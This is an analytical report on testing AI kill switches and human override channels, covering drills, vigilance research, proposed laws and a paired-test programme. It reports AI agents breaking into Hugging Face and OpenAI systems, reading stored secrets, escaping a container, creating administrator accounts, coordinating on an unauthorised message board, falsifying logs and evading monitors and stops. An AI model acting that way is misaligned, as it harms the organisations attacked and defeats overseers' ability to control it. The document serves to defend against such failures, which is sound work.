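A person who watches for something rare tends to miss it, even without any distracting alarms. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task similar to searching X-rays of luggage. The researchers varied how often a tool was present:

| Pictures containing a tool | Tools missed |
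|---|---|
| **50%** | 7% |
| **10%** | 16% |
| **1%** | 30% |

Later experiments by Wolfe's group indicated that people become less willing to report a target when they expect not to find one. The searchers could see as well as before. In the terms used for gates, they had moved their cut-off, so they made fewer false alarms and more misses.

Other psychologists objected that many of the misses were slips of the finger. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that the effect largely disappeared when searchers could correct their last answer, because people who press "no" hundreds of times in a row sometimes press it before they can stop themselves. Wolfe and colleagues replied with harder searches in which people still missed rare targets even when they could correct their answers. Someone who approves an AI agent's actions could make both kinds of error, and an undo button would fix only the slips.

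The effect also appears among professionals. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the normal work of a screening clinic over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When some of them read the same images in a laboratory test, where half the cases showed cancer, they missed 12%. A test with unrealistically many targets can therefore make people look much more reliable than they are at work.

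Airports routinely test screeners with planted targets. In a technique called threat image projection, software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. It then displays a message saying that the image was a test if the screener reports it, or that the screener missed it if the bag goes through. These images measure performance, provide immediate feedback and make threats seem less rare.

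Some experimental evidence supports this. In a 2007 study, Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways to stop people missing rare targets, and most failed. A short burst of practice with many targets and full feedback did work, and people kept searching well when targets became rare again.

However, planted images test only whether a screener can spot a picture on a screen, not whether colleagues would then find the weapon in the bag. A screener who has seen the whole collection may also come to recognise the pictures. In 2015, when planted images had been in use for years, ABC News reported that undercover testers from the US Department of Homeland Security had carried mock weapons or explosives past airport security in 67 of 70 attempts.

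### Switching off working computers

Large computing companies run drills by breaking their own systems. In the early 2000s, Amazon began holding GameDays, exercises in which engineers deliberately caused major failures to see whether services and staff could cope. Netflix built Chaos Monkey, a program that shuts down working servers at random, so that its engineers had to design services that could survive the loss. Facebook's storms were similar drills, but they had never included the loss of its backbone.

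These exercises differ in how much they test people. Chaos Monkey mostly tests whether software recovers without help. Netflix ran it during working hours so that engineers would be on hand if something went wrong. This was sensible, but it meant the exercise could not show whether anyone would respond at night.

*Weathering the Unexpected* (Krishnan, 2012) explains that in Google's Disaster Recovery Testing (DiRT) exercise, the company breaks live systems and also forbids certain key staff and leaders from helping. This shows whether the organisation depends on knowledge that only one person has. An ordinary drill might never reveal this dependence, because the expert would step in and the drill would succeed.

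Google has also used outages to correct overconfidence. Its internal service Chubby failed so rarely that other teams began building products that could not work without it. Google's engineers then began taking Chubby down on purpose in any quarter when it had been more reliable than promised. The outages showed which products depended on Chubby while engineers were ready to restore it.

All these companies accept a small, controlled harm to find a larger one. That works if they can end the exercise quickly. A team that switches off a server can switch it back on, but stopping an AI system mid-task may lose work or leave the task unfinished. A laboratory therefore has to know what harm a stop could do before it runs one as a drill.

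### Should people know that a drill is coming?

An announced drill mostly measures what people can do when they are ready. Srigley and colleagues (2014) found that staff in a Canadian hospital used the hand-rub dispensers about three times as often when an auditor was in sight. An engineer who knows that the test page will arrive at 2 p.m. will probably have a charged phone, a working login and the instructions open.

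Announced drills are still useful because they let people practise without panic and let the organisation try a dangerous step with extra staff standing by. They can also find faults such as broken equipment or a locked door, which are there whether or not people expect the drill. But the response time from an announced drill is close to a best case, so the organisation should not report it as the time it expects in an emergency.

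An unannounced drill can do harm even when it exposes a serious weakness, as one did in Hawaii on 13 January 2018. A supervisor at the state's emergency agency ran a missile drill during a change of shift. The recorded message included the words "exercise, exercise, exercise" but also "this is not a drill". An officer who later said he had believed the attack was real sent an alert to phones across the state, telling more than a million people that a missile was on its way. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction, partly because it had never prepared one.

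A more general objection is that drills are false alarms. Suppose a laboratory has one real emergency a year and runs a surprise drill every month. Twelve of the thirteen alarms will be drills, so an engineer who assumes each alarm is a drill will be right 92% of the time. People do seem to adjust to such odds. Bonafide and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which people quickly learned to ignore unreliable alarms or respond to them more slowly. Simmons and Sutter (2009) found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of recent warnings had been false.

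But people learn something different from a drill than from a false alarm. Responding to a false alarm wastes a trip, while ignoring it has no penalty. When a drill's results are measured, people get credit for responding and have to explain why if they ignored it. Planted images in baggage work this way. The nurses' behaviour is consistent with this. Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue* reports that those in the 2017 study responded faster if they had already dealt with an alarm that needed intervention.

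The effect of drills on alarm fatigue also depends on how many other alarms people hear. Each San Francisco hospital bed produced 187 audible alarms a day, so a monthly drill could hardly make fatigue worse there. If an engineer's pager almost never sounds, however, nearly every alarm they hear would be a drill. The objection that drills cause alarm fatigue is therefore strongest for rarely used stop controls, which most need testing. It can be met if engineers have to complete the same steps in a drill as in an emergency and learn which it was only afterwards. No study appears to have compared announced and unannounced drills for people who oversee AI systems.

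### People who approve and interrupt AI agents

Many AI agents ask a person for permission before they run a command or change a file. This makes the person part of the gate, so the gate depends on how much attention they give each request. After too many requests, people tend to approve without reading, which is called approval fatigue and makes the gate little better than having none.

Anthropic has published some of the few relevant figures. *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding tool, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission requests. That does not prove the users were inattentive, because most of the requests were probably harmless and a careful reviewer would approve those too. Distinguishing inattention from careful review would require knowing how many of the approved requests should have been refused.

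An earlier post, *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), warned that constant requests can lead people to stop paying attention to what they are approving. Anthropic's remedy was a sandbox, which confines the agent to certain files and network connections and lets it work freely within those limits. In the company's internal use, the sandbox reduced permission requests by 84%.

An example shows why that could help. Suppose an agent makes 200 requests a day, one in 1,000 is dangerous, and its user is willing to spend ten minutes a day reviewing them:

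| | Without a sandbox | With a sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| **Requests a day** | 200 | 32 |
| **Time for each request** | 3 seconds | 19 seconds |
| **Share that are dangerous** | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 160 |

The user has six times as long for each request and sees dangerous requests among far fewer safe ones, assuming that every dangerous request still reaches the user. If the sandbox permits some harmful actions without asking, the user will never see them, just as a nurse never hears an alarm whose threshold is set too high. Even at 1 in 160, dangerous requests are rarer than the tools that Wolfe's volunteers missed 30% of the time, though reading a command is a different task from searching a picture.

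Users may also change how they supervise. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), another Anthropic study, found that new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to watch the work and step in instead of approving each step. That could be better supervision, provided they are actually watching.

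An agent that asks for permission waits for an answer, so a distracted user causes only a delay, but an agent that works until someone stops it keeps going while the user is away. Surapani and colleagues argue that people must be able to intervene while an agent is working, and a log read the next morning doesn't let them do that.

A stop button doesn't help if nobody is ready to press it. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control. Much of the testing so far has left the person out. Qin and colleagues' simulation drew its human approvals at random, and the shutdown experiments sent the stop command automatically. These tests can show whether the software obeys, but they skip the earlier human steps that fail most often on a hospital ward.

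Planted requests could measure those missing links, much as planted images do at airports. A reviewer might occasionally receive a request to delete a dummy database, and the system would record whether the reviewer refused it and how long the decision took. Approving the request must cause no harm. Some planted requests should look alarming but deserve approval, because a reviewer who learns that every strange request is a trap will start refusing legitimate ones.

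## What kill-switch laws and proposals would verify

No US federal law requires AI companies to be able to stop their models or to practise stopping them. Legislators have begun to propose such laws, usually called "kill switch" laws. Feldgoise and colleagues use the term "kill switch" for any system that lets an organisation rapidly shut down processes it believes are contributing to a harmful event.

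A law could require a company to have a kill switch, to show that it works, or to hold regular drills with the people who would use it in an emergency. A script that an engineer wrote last year might satisfy the first requirement. A demonstration would show that the script worked that day. Regular drills could also reveal that a login has expired or that the engineer has changed teams.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

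Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) in the US House on July 23, 2026. It would apply to companies that offer very large AI systems to others and earned at least $500 million from those systems in the previous year. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to write rules requiring these companies to "maintain a technical capability" to stop a model from running, end users' access to it, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down.

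Supporters of the kill-switch bill expect companies to be able to shut systems down in practice. In the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI complains that no law guarantees companies "can actually shut a system down". The bill wouldn't guarantee this either, because it doesn't expressly require anyone to test a shutdown capability, demonstrate it or rehearse its use. The Secretary would have to publish standards for shutting systems down, but companies wouldn't have to follow them.

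The Secretary might still be able to require tests under this wording. A shutdown mechanism that doesn't work is hardly a capability, so the Secretary could write rules under which maintaining the capability includes testing it. But a company could object that Congress described the audits it wanted, and that all of them would come after an emergency.

Those audits would follow a shutdown order. The Secretary could issue one after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that a serious incident had occurred. The company would have to preserve the model and its records, notify users where practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The Secretary would then have to verify compliance through an audit, an inspection or the system's own data. This rule is sound, but the checks would come too late to find a latent fault before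 the emergency.

Another clause weakens the incentive to look for faults. A technical defect that puts a company in breach doesn't count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This lets a company that finds a broken stop control in a drill repair it without fear of a fine. But on a literal reading, a company that never tested its control, and learned it was broken only when an order arrived, could also avoid a penalty by repairing it within 30 days.

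The government might not hear about failed drills either. Companies would have to report incidents such as a system interfering with a lawful shutdown instruction, but the definition of an incident excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. If an agent kept running during a planned shutdown test, the company could fix the problem, or decide it didn't matter, without telling anyone.

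### How long an order could take

The bill sets no deadline for a halt. The Secretary could presumably put one in an order, but a company couldn't prepare for a deadline it hadn't seen. The steps before the order could take much longer than the halt itself. A company would have up to 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, and the Secretary would then have to consult two other officials. A drill timed from the order's arrival would not measure these earlier steps.

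The bill also has no procedure for companies to check that an order is genuine. An official order is easier to verify than an anonymous message because the company can telephone the department, but someone has to know which number to call and who will answer at 3 a.m. Defying an order could bring penalties of up to $20 million a day, so a company would have good reason to obey a convincing forgery, and doing so would cause harm if hospitals or utilities depend on the model.

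The fine would deter larger companies less. A fine of $20 million is about two weeks' revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year from its AI systems, but only about three and a half hours' revenue for one that earns $50 billion.

Besides H.R. 9917, Feldgoise and colleagues link to S. 5417 in the Senate and a House bill from Representative Kean as proposals to require kill switches.

### California would ask for a demonstration

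California has come closer to requiring a test. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most advanced models to implement shutdown capabilities and included third-party auditing among its other safeguards, according to the California State Assembly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In September 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI agents had attacked outside systems, Newsom revived the idea in an executive order, as Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. The order asked experts to consider a shutoff but didn't require one, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026).

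In the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026), Jason Goldman, one of the four experts, listed "whether a model can be reliably shut down" among the hardest questions in AI safety governance.

California published its recommendations on November 18. They would require companies to develop "verified risk-containment protocols" for shutting down their models, according to the Governor's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a CalMatters story published by Lost Coast Outpost, says companies would have to "demonstrate the ability to shut down models in emergencies".

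The difference between those descriptions matters in practice because an auditor could verify a protocol by reading it, whereas a company has to use an ability to demonstrate it. The company might make the demonstration easy by choosing the date, putting its best engineers on duty and stopping a single idle copy of the model. That test would be worth doing, but it would not show whether the person on call on an ordinary night could stop thousands of busy agents.

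Under the recommendations, independent testers would also check companies' models throughout training, development and deployment. It would make sense to test shutdown at each stage too, because a stop control that works on a finished product may not reach agents the company uses internally. The governor's announcement doesn't specify how often shutdown tests would take place or who would have to take part.

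Much would depend on who judged the demonstration. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. The experts want the state to license auditors and perhaps assign them to companies, so that a company can't choose a lenient one. They would also cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, which would do more to speed up a real shutdown than making the switch a few seconds faster.

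State officials could order a shutdown themselves if a company refused to contain a dangerous system. All of this would need legislation. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with the legislature, which returns on December 7, to put "real shutdown authority into law".

### The European stop button

The stop-button requirement in Article 14 of the EU AI Act is already law, but companies don't have to comply with it yet. An amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for some and August 2, 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

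On its own, Article 14 is only another duty to have a control. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems before selling them, to ensure that they meet the Act's requirements, including Article 14. Article 26 requires organisations that use a high-risk system to give its oversight to staff with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither Article 9 nor Article 26 requires the provider and the organisation using the system to rehearse a stop together.

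The duties also depend on how a company uses its AI. "High-risk" uses include screening job applicants and helping to run critical infrastructure. Article 14 would not normally cover a laboratory's most capable model when the laboratory uses it for its own research.

| Text | Must have a stop control | Must show that it works beforehand | Must exercise it regularly with its operators |
|---|---|---|---|
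| **AI Kill Switch Act (bill)** | Yes | No express duty | No |
| **California's recommendations** | Yes | Yes, by demonstration | Not in the published summary |
| **EU AI Act (duties postponed)** | Yes, for high-risk systems | Yes, by testing before sale | No, but operators need training |

Most other rules require less. Perez surveyed 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements about stopping a system in only seven. None of the 40 fully specified how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when the system could run again.

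### What the June order showed about speed

The US government has already had one major AI service withdrawn at short notice without a kill-switch law. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used its powers over exports to issue the order that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Perez, who relies on Anthropic's statement and press reports, the order is unpublished and the government has not stated its exact legal basis. Lieu's office calls the order an awkward use of an export law.

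Perez cites an Axios story headlined "Anthropic Had 90 Minutes to Take Down Fable After Trump Admin Demand". If the story is right, a large company can withdraw a product used around the world within hours of receiving an order it disagrees with. But 90 minutes is the government's reported deadline, not a measurement of how long each step took. This was also close to a best case, because Anthropic knew where its models were running, controlled the servers' software and chose to comply, and nobody has suggested that the models resisted.

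The order exposed a different weakness, which is that a company may be able to shut down its whole service but not part of it. Anthropic could withdraw the models from everyone but not from foreign nationals alone. The AI Kill Switch Act calls for both capabilities, since it lists the suspension of particular accounts and users separately. A test that only shut down the whole service would not check whether the company could suspend particular users.

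The ban on foreign nationals included Anthropic's own employees. There is no report that this slowed the withdrawal, but such an order could bar the engineer who knows how to carry out a withdrawal, or the one who has to repair the fault that prompted it. Companies would benefit from including this in a drill.

The AI Kill Switch Act probably would not have authorised the June order, although its sponsors present it as a response to the episode. The government was worried about a method of getting past Fable 5's safeguards, and nobody had shown that the method had caused harm. Under the bill, the Secretary could issue an order only after an incident, such as an AI system causing ten deaths, hiding its actions from a monitor or pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. Tricking a model into answering a forbidden question doesn't clearly fit any of these.

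### Who can reach the switch

People often suggest cutting off the electricity when a company can't or won't stop its own system. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, concludes that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully do this fast enough. If the companies involved refused to act, the realistic route would be through the courts.

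Colgan and colleagues treat a power cut as the last of six steps, each with a different owner:

| Step | Who can take it | How it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Detect the problem** | Developer or the company using the system | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| **Disconnect it or revoke its credentials** | Developer or cloud provider | The agent has credentials nobody knows about |
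| **Shut down the model** | Developer | Copies are running on other companies' machines |
| **Shut down the building** | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| **Force a network disconnection** | Internet and data-centre companies | Someone misses a connection |
| **Cut the grid supply** | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the agent moves to computers abroad |

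In two recent events, data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on backup power. Owners install this equipment because most customers want protection from unwanted shutdowns, but it would also defeat a deliberate one. A utility could open its switch, record a successful test and leave every server in the building running.

Testing the full power cut would mean shutting off the generators and batteries too. In a shared building, that would interrupt customers who had nothing to do with the AI system, so nobody is likely to do it often. Officials could rehearse the earlier steps, including finding the building, reaching the operator and getting a judge's order, with much less disruption.

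Colgan and colleagues give a good reason to doubt that the six steps would fail independently. A capable system could feed its operators false logs, deceive the people who would order a shutdown, and create credentials for itself, all in the same week, so several failures would have a common cause. This is a reason to distrust calculations that assume independence. For example, if each step failed in one emergency out of ten, such a calculation would put the chance of all six failing together at one in a million.

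The paper illustrates this with a mid-sized firm that licenses a powerful model, adapts it into an agent for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented machines. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations while sending the firm falsified logs. The model's original developer has no control over it. The AI Kill Switch Act might not help, because a mid-sized firm could easily earn less than the $500 million threshold, and the original developer's duty covers only its own systems. Running a model also takes far less computing power than training one, so a search would have to cover many more buildings.

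Feldgoise and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion from the engineering side, that officials should choose the least disruptive intervention that would halt the incident. An intervention at any level can be narrow or broad, affecting anything from a single chip to a whole data centre, or from one internet address to many. To choose the least disruptive one, officials need to know where the incident comes from, which OpenAI took four days to establish in the Hugging Face attack.

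Colgan and colleagues criticize current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would carry out the decision. The criticism fits the AI Kill Switch Act fairly well, since the Act sets out a detailed procedure for orders and appeals but describes the switch only briefly. It fits California's call for a demonstration less well.

### The case against a mandate

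Some opponents think a kill switch would be more dangerous than the AI, as the Washington Examiner opinion piece *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues. The title overstates the matter, but the worry behind it is serious. If traffic control, hospitals and power companies come to rely on a few AI models, whoever controls the switch for those models can disrupt all these services at once. An attacker would want that power, and so might a government hostile to a company.

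The AI Kill Switch Act addresses wrongful orders. It requires the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules, to keep any order proportionate, and to report to Congress afterwards. A company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but would have to obey the order in the meantime. The Secretary would then have five days to respond, and failure to respond would count as a refusal. After that, the company could go to court. A mistaken shutdown could therefore last most of a week before a judge reviewed it, which would be tolerable for a chatbot but too long for a system that schedules surgery.

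The June order illustrates this worry. The government disclosed no specific national-security finding, and Fable 5 did not return worldwide until July 1. Anthropic's position supports a better law rather than no law. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

Other critics think legislators are acting before they know what they want. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier and Lisa Klaassen (2026) warn that it remains unclear who would activate a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. In September, Senator John Kennedy tried to advance his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence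 risks*, 2026). Senator Rand Paul blocked it, citing the risks and the need to understand AI regulation better, according to Bolt's *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI ‘Kill Switch’ Bill* (2026), which supports his decision.

Perez's data also raise doubts about whether a lack of switches is the problem. Of the 241 AI incidents in that study that were stopped, built-in technical controls stopped only 32. Companies withdrawing their products, government agencies, courts and service providers stopped the other 209. These figures suggest that legislators might do better to give more people the authority to stop a system than to require another switch. But most of the incidents involved simple tools, such as software that produces false information. For agents, the gap was mostly technical, though only six of the 30 technical gaps involved the kind of software agents that worry Congress, so the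 evidence is thin either way.

A duty to run tests would have drawbacks. Each full shutdown interrupts users, and too many could exhaust their patience, much as weekly tests would have worn out the breakers at Salem. A detailed rule might also go out of date quickly, or encourage companies to practice only the test the regulator had chosen. These are good reasons to let companies test parts of a system and to leave the method to rules that an agency can revise, but weaker reasons to omit the duty altogether, as the AI Kill Switch Act does. A company that has never tried its switch can't know what a real order would interrupt.

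## How an AI laboratory could test its override channels

OpenAI has published a detailed timeline of stopping its own agents, but it comes from an emergency and not a drill. In July 2026, the agents that broke into Hugging Face also attacked OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI's technical report on the incident lists what happened on July 19 after a security tool raised an alert:

| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since the alert |
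|---|---|---|
| **12:03** | The tool flags unusual activity in an internal software store | 0 |
| **14:43** | Agents use stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets | 2 hours 40 minutes |
| **15:59** | Agents break out of a container and take full control of the machine running it | 3 hours 56 minutes |
| **16:48** | An agent creates an administrator account | 4 hours 45 minutes |
| **17:37** | Staff begin to stop the agents' runs | 5 hours 34 minutes |

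Staff had fully blocked new runs by July 20. They probably spent much of the five and a half hours working out what the alert meant, because OpenAI only later connected it to the hacking evaluation the agents were taking. The timeline doesn't separate that work from any time staff spent finding someone with the authority to stop the runs or getting the stop to take effect, but a drill could time each step.

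### What OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed

OpenAI changed its procedures after the attack. It now runs software that reads the reasoning its models write as they work, and it aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the software finding a problem. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged can't show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Under these targets, an agent could keep working for up to an hour after the software found a problem before anyone had to pause it. Even with that delay, staff could have paused the agents on July 19 before they read the secrets.

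In an August post, OpenAI promises clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. It also says that one of its teams had seen an agent using an unauthorised message board in late May, and acknowledges that some early signals should have led to a faster response.

When OpenAI described its tools for stopping evaluations, it was still building one to halt them across the whole organisation by workload, agent type or task, and another to end an evaluation automatically if nobody responds to the alert. It eventually aims for fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems. OpenAI also told House Democrats about this work, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability*. By November 18, OpenAI was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards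 after security incident* (2026).

OpenAI's plan of action includes automated probes that regularly check whether its security controls work. The plan doesn't mention a drill in which the people on call have to stop a run, and it gives no figures for how often or how quickly they have stopped one. OpenAI reports that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is good evidence about detection, but it can't show that anyone would have woken up, understood the page and stopped the right runs.

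According to Scribner (2026) in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, Anthropic has concentrated on testing whether AI monitors can spot sabotage. In one experiment, the monitors had ten chances to catch each of 40 simulated attacks. They missed 20 of the attacks every time and caught only eight every time. They caught the other twelve in some trials but not others, so a single trial of each would have given a misleading result. Zhu and Cai note a similar problem in tests of customer-service agents, which can look much less reliable when they must succeed on every one of several attempts.

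These results concern detection, and Scribner reports no test of what Anthropic's staff do once a monitor has flagged an agent. Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June doesn't show how they would respond, because stopping one misbehaving group of agents inside the company probably involves different people and tools.

### Who may stop what, and by which route

A fuller test programme could combine methods from authentication, industrial safety and hospital drills. The combination proposed below is not an established standard.

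The laboratory first needs a list of its legitimate principals and the channels they would use. Part of the list might look like this:

| Who | What they may stop | Normal route | If that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Customer** | Their own agents | Stop button in the product | Support line |
| **Engineer on call** | Any internal run | Control panel | Emergency credential |
| **Head of safety** | All use of a model | Order to the engineer on call | A named deputy gives the order |
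| **Cloud provider** | Machines it hosts | Shuts down the machines | Cuts their network connection |
| **Outside victim** | Nothing directly | Emergency phone number | Contact through the cloud provider |

Writing the list can expose a fault before anyone runs a test. Two managers may each believe the other has the authority to stop a training run, or the emergency phone number may reach an office that closes at six. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School argues that companies must decide in advance how they will respond, and that those without the right policies "have no prayer" of making a kill switch work (Hall, 2026, *What even is an AI kill switch?*).

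Each channel may also have several settings that need separate tests. MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, sells Agent Kill Switch, which can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a customer's entire account.

MuleSoft's product stops an agent by blocking its credentials, and the company promises that the stop order holds "even if the agent tries to evade it". In the July attack, OpenAI's agents found other people's Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and forged an administrator credential for OpenAI's own software store. A switch can't block a credential that nobody knows the agent has. A hard test of MuleSoft's promise would be to secretly give a dummy agent a spare credential, order it to stop, and see whether it can still reach anything.

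The list should also include the tools that responders rely on. When Hugging Face's staff asked commercial AI models to analyse data from the attack, the models' safeguards blocked the requests, according to SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation. Responders who expect to use an AI model in an emergency should use it in the drill, with realistic attack data.

### Testing commands in pairs

The core of the programme is a set of paired tests, each containing a command that must work and a nearly identical one that must fail. A gate passes a pair only if it handles both commands correctly, so a gate that refuses everything or admits everything passes none. A gate that decides at random passes one pair in four, so its chance of passing ten in a row is about one in a million.

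The two commands should differ in only one respect, so that a failure reveals what the gate is getting wrong. The pairs should also cover the conditions in which people are most likely to have trouble:

| Condition | Must work | Must fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary day** | A customer stops their own agents | The same customer tries to stop another customer's agents |
| **Night shift, lost phone** | The engineer on call logs in with a spare security key | Someone logs in with the phone after the engineer has reported it lost |
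| **Expired credential** | The emergency credential stops a run | The emergency credential restarts the run |
| **Failed network** | A new signed command arrives over the backup connection | A copy of yesterday's signed command arrives the same way |
| **Absent manager** | The current deputy approves a restart | Last month's deputy approves a restart |
| **Several agents at work** | An operator tells a paused agent to resume | Another agent tells it to resume |

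The last pair comes from the Hugging Face attack. One agent had paused after reasoning that it should not run unauthorised code on another company's systems. Another agent then wrote "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and continued.

Before sending each command, testers need to write down the correct response according to the laboratory's policy. Otherwise they may be tempted to accept whatever the gate does. For example, a laboratory that follows the cost rule might want a coding agent to obey an unsigned message asking it to pause, even though the message looks like an invalid command. Testers could pair this with an unsigned message asking the agent to pause its safety monitor, which the agent should refuse.

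Some protections act when a message doesn't arrive, and these need paired tests too. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggests in Hall's article that data-centre chips could run only while they receive a signal from the authorities every minute. A tester would withhold the signal for several minutes to check that the chips stop, then delay it by less than the permitted margin to check that they keep running. OpenAI could test its planned automatic cut-off by arranging for nobody to answer a page.

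Early tests should change one condition at a time, so that a failure is easier to explain. Later tests should combine conditions, because an engineer who can cope with either a lost phone or a failed network may be stuck when both happen at 3 a.m.

### Checking from outside that the system has stopped

A message reading "stopped" may come from the system that was supposed to stop. Zhu and Cai call an agent's success verifiable only if evidence other than the model's own report can confirm it, and the same standard suits a claim that a system has stopped.

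A laboratory's monitoring may not be independent enough either. The secrets that OpenAI's agents read on July 19 included credentials for the sensors of its security monitoring tool. The timeline doesn't record the agents using them, but an agent with such credentials might be able to make a running process appear stopped.

The laboratory could have every test agent contact an outside server once a second. The server runs on its own clock, and the agents have no permission to change its records. The contacts stop if the agents halt, but they would also stop if the network failed, so the tester should ask the cloud provider which processes are still running.

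The tester should then keep watching, because a system can start again. A scheduler may automatically relaunch a job that has disappeared, or the agents may find another way to continue. On July 6, OpenAI brought a rebuilt version of its software store online, which closed the route that agents had used to gain administrator powers. A test that ended at that point would have counted as a success, even though agents reached the internet through the rebuilt store about 47 hours later.

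### What to record

The most useful times to record are those of the first warning, the decision to stop, the command, its acceptance, and the last effect of the agents' work. Stopping current runs and blocking new ones need separate times, since OpenAI's staff began stopping runs on July 19 but may not have finished blocking new ones until the next day.

False rejections should include every legitimate attempt that failed to get through by the deadline, even if the person succeeded later by another route. Testers should record how many people gave up and how many never tried because they thought they lacked permission. They should also count the invalid commands that got through.

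When a stop fails, the step where the failure appears may not be the step that needs fixing. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that operate ordinary software, distinguishes where a failure becomes visible from where someone introduced the conditions for it. For example, an engineer's login might fail during a drill in November because an administrator cleaned up old permissions in May. Resetting the login would fix that engineer's problem, but the next cleanup could cause it again.

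The record of a drill should include recovery, because people will hesitate to use a stop they can't undo. After the July attack, OpenAI assessed workloads individually before letting them resume, and a significant number stayed paused while it moved them to more secure systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. A drill can measure how long a safe restart takes and how much work the stop destroyed. It should also check that every safeguard is running again, since a hurried restart might leave one off.

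When some systems are halted, another system has to take over important work. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) gives driving as an example. It sets out research priorities from a meeting of more than 100 AI specialists in Singapore in April 2025, and calls for a numerical measure of how far a system is under meaningful human control. The times and error rates from paired tests would provide only part of such a measure.

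Existing measurements of interruption each cover only part of the channel. The shutdown experiments didn't include a person trying to stop the system. Anthropic counted how often users interrupted Claude Code, but that count doesn't include users who tried to stop it and failed. A full drill would track a person's attempt from start to finish and confirm whether it took effect.

### How much twelve successful drills prove

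A laboratory that runs one full drill a month for a year could see all twelve succeed by luck, even if the channel is unreliable. If the channel fails in a proportion p of emergencies, and the drills are independent, the chance of twelve successes in a row is (1 − p)¹². When p is 22%, that chance is about 5%. Twelve successes therefore rule out failure rates above about 22% at the 95% confidence level, but not lower ones.

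The same reasoning gives a useful shortcut for any number of tests, n. The highest failure rate that the record leaves open is the value of p for which a clean record has a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

- Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is very close to −3.
- When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p.
- So np is about 3, and p is about 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It is slightly too pessimistic for small numbers of tests and very accurate for large ones:

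| Tests without a failure | Rule of three | Exact limit |
|---|---|---|
| **12** | 25% | 22% |
| **60** | 5% | 4.9% |
| **300** | 1% | 1.0% |
| **3,000** | 0.1% | 0.1% |

A laboratory needs about 300 tests without a failure to show that a channel fails less than 1% of the time. At one test a month, that would take 25 years. The rule of three stops applying once a test fails. One failure in twelve tests raises the upper limit on the failure rate to 34%, and a laboratory that has seen one failure needs about 475 tests in total to bring that limit below 1%.

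Twelve drills are still worth running because they are good at finding serious faults. If a channel fails half the time, twelve drills will almost certainly produce at least one failure. The chance is 93% if the channel fails 20% of the time, but only 11% if it fails 1% of the time. A laboratory that has never held a drill is more likely to have a large fault than one that has held fifty, so it may learn the most from its first year of drills.

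### Combining automated tests with full drills

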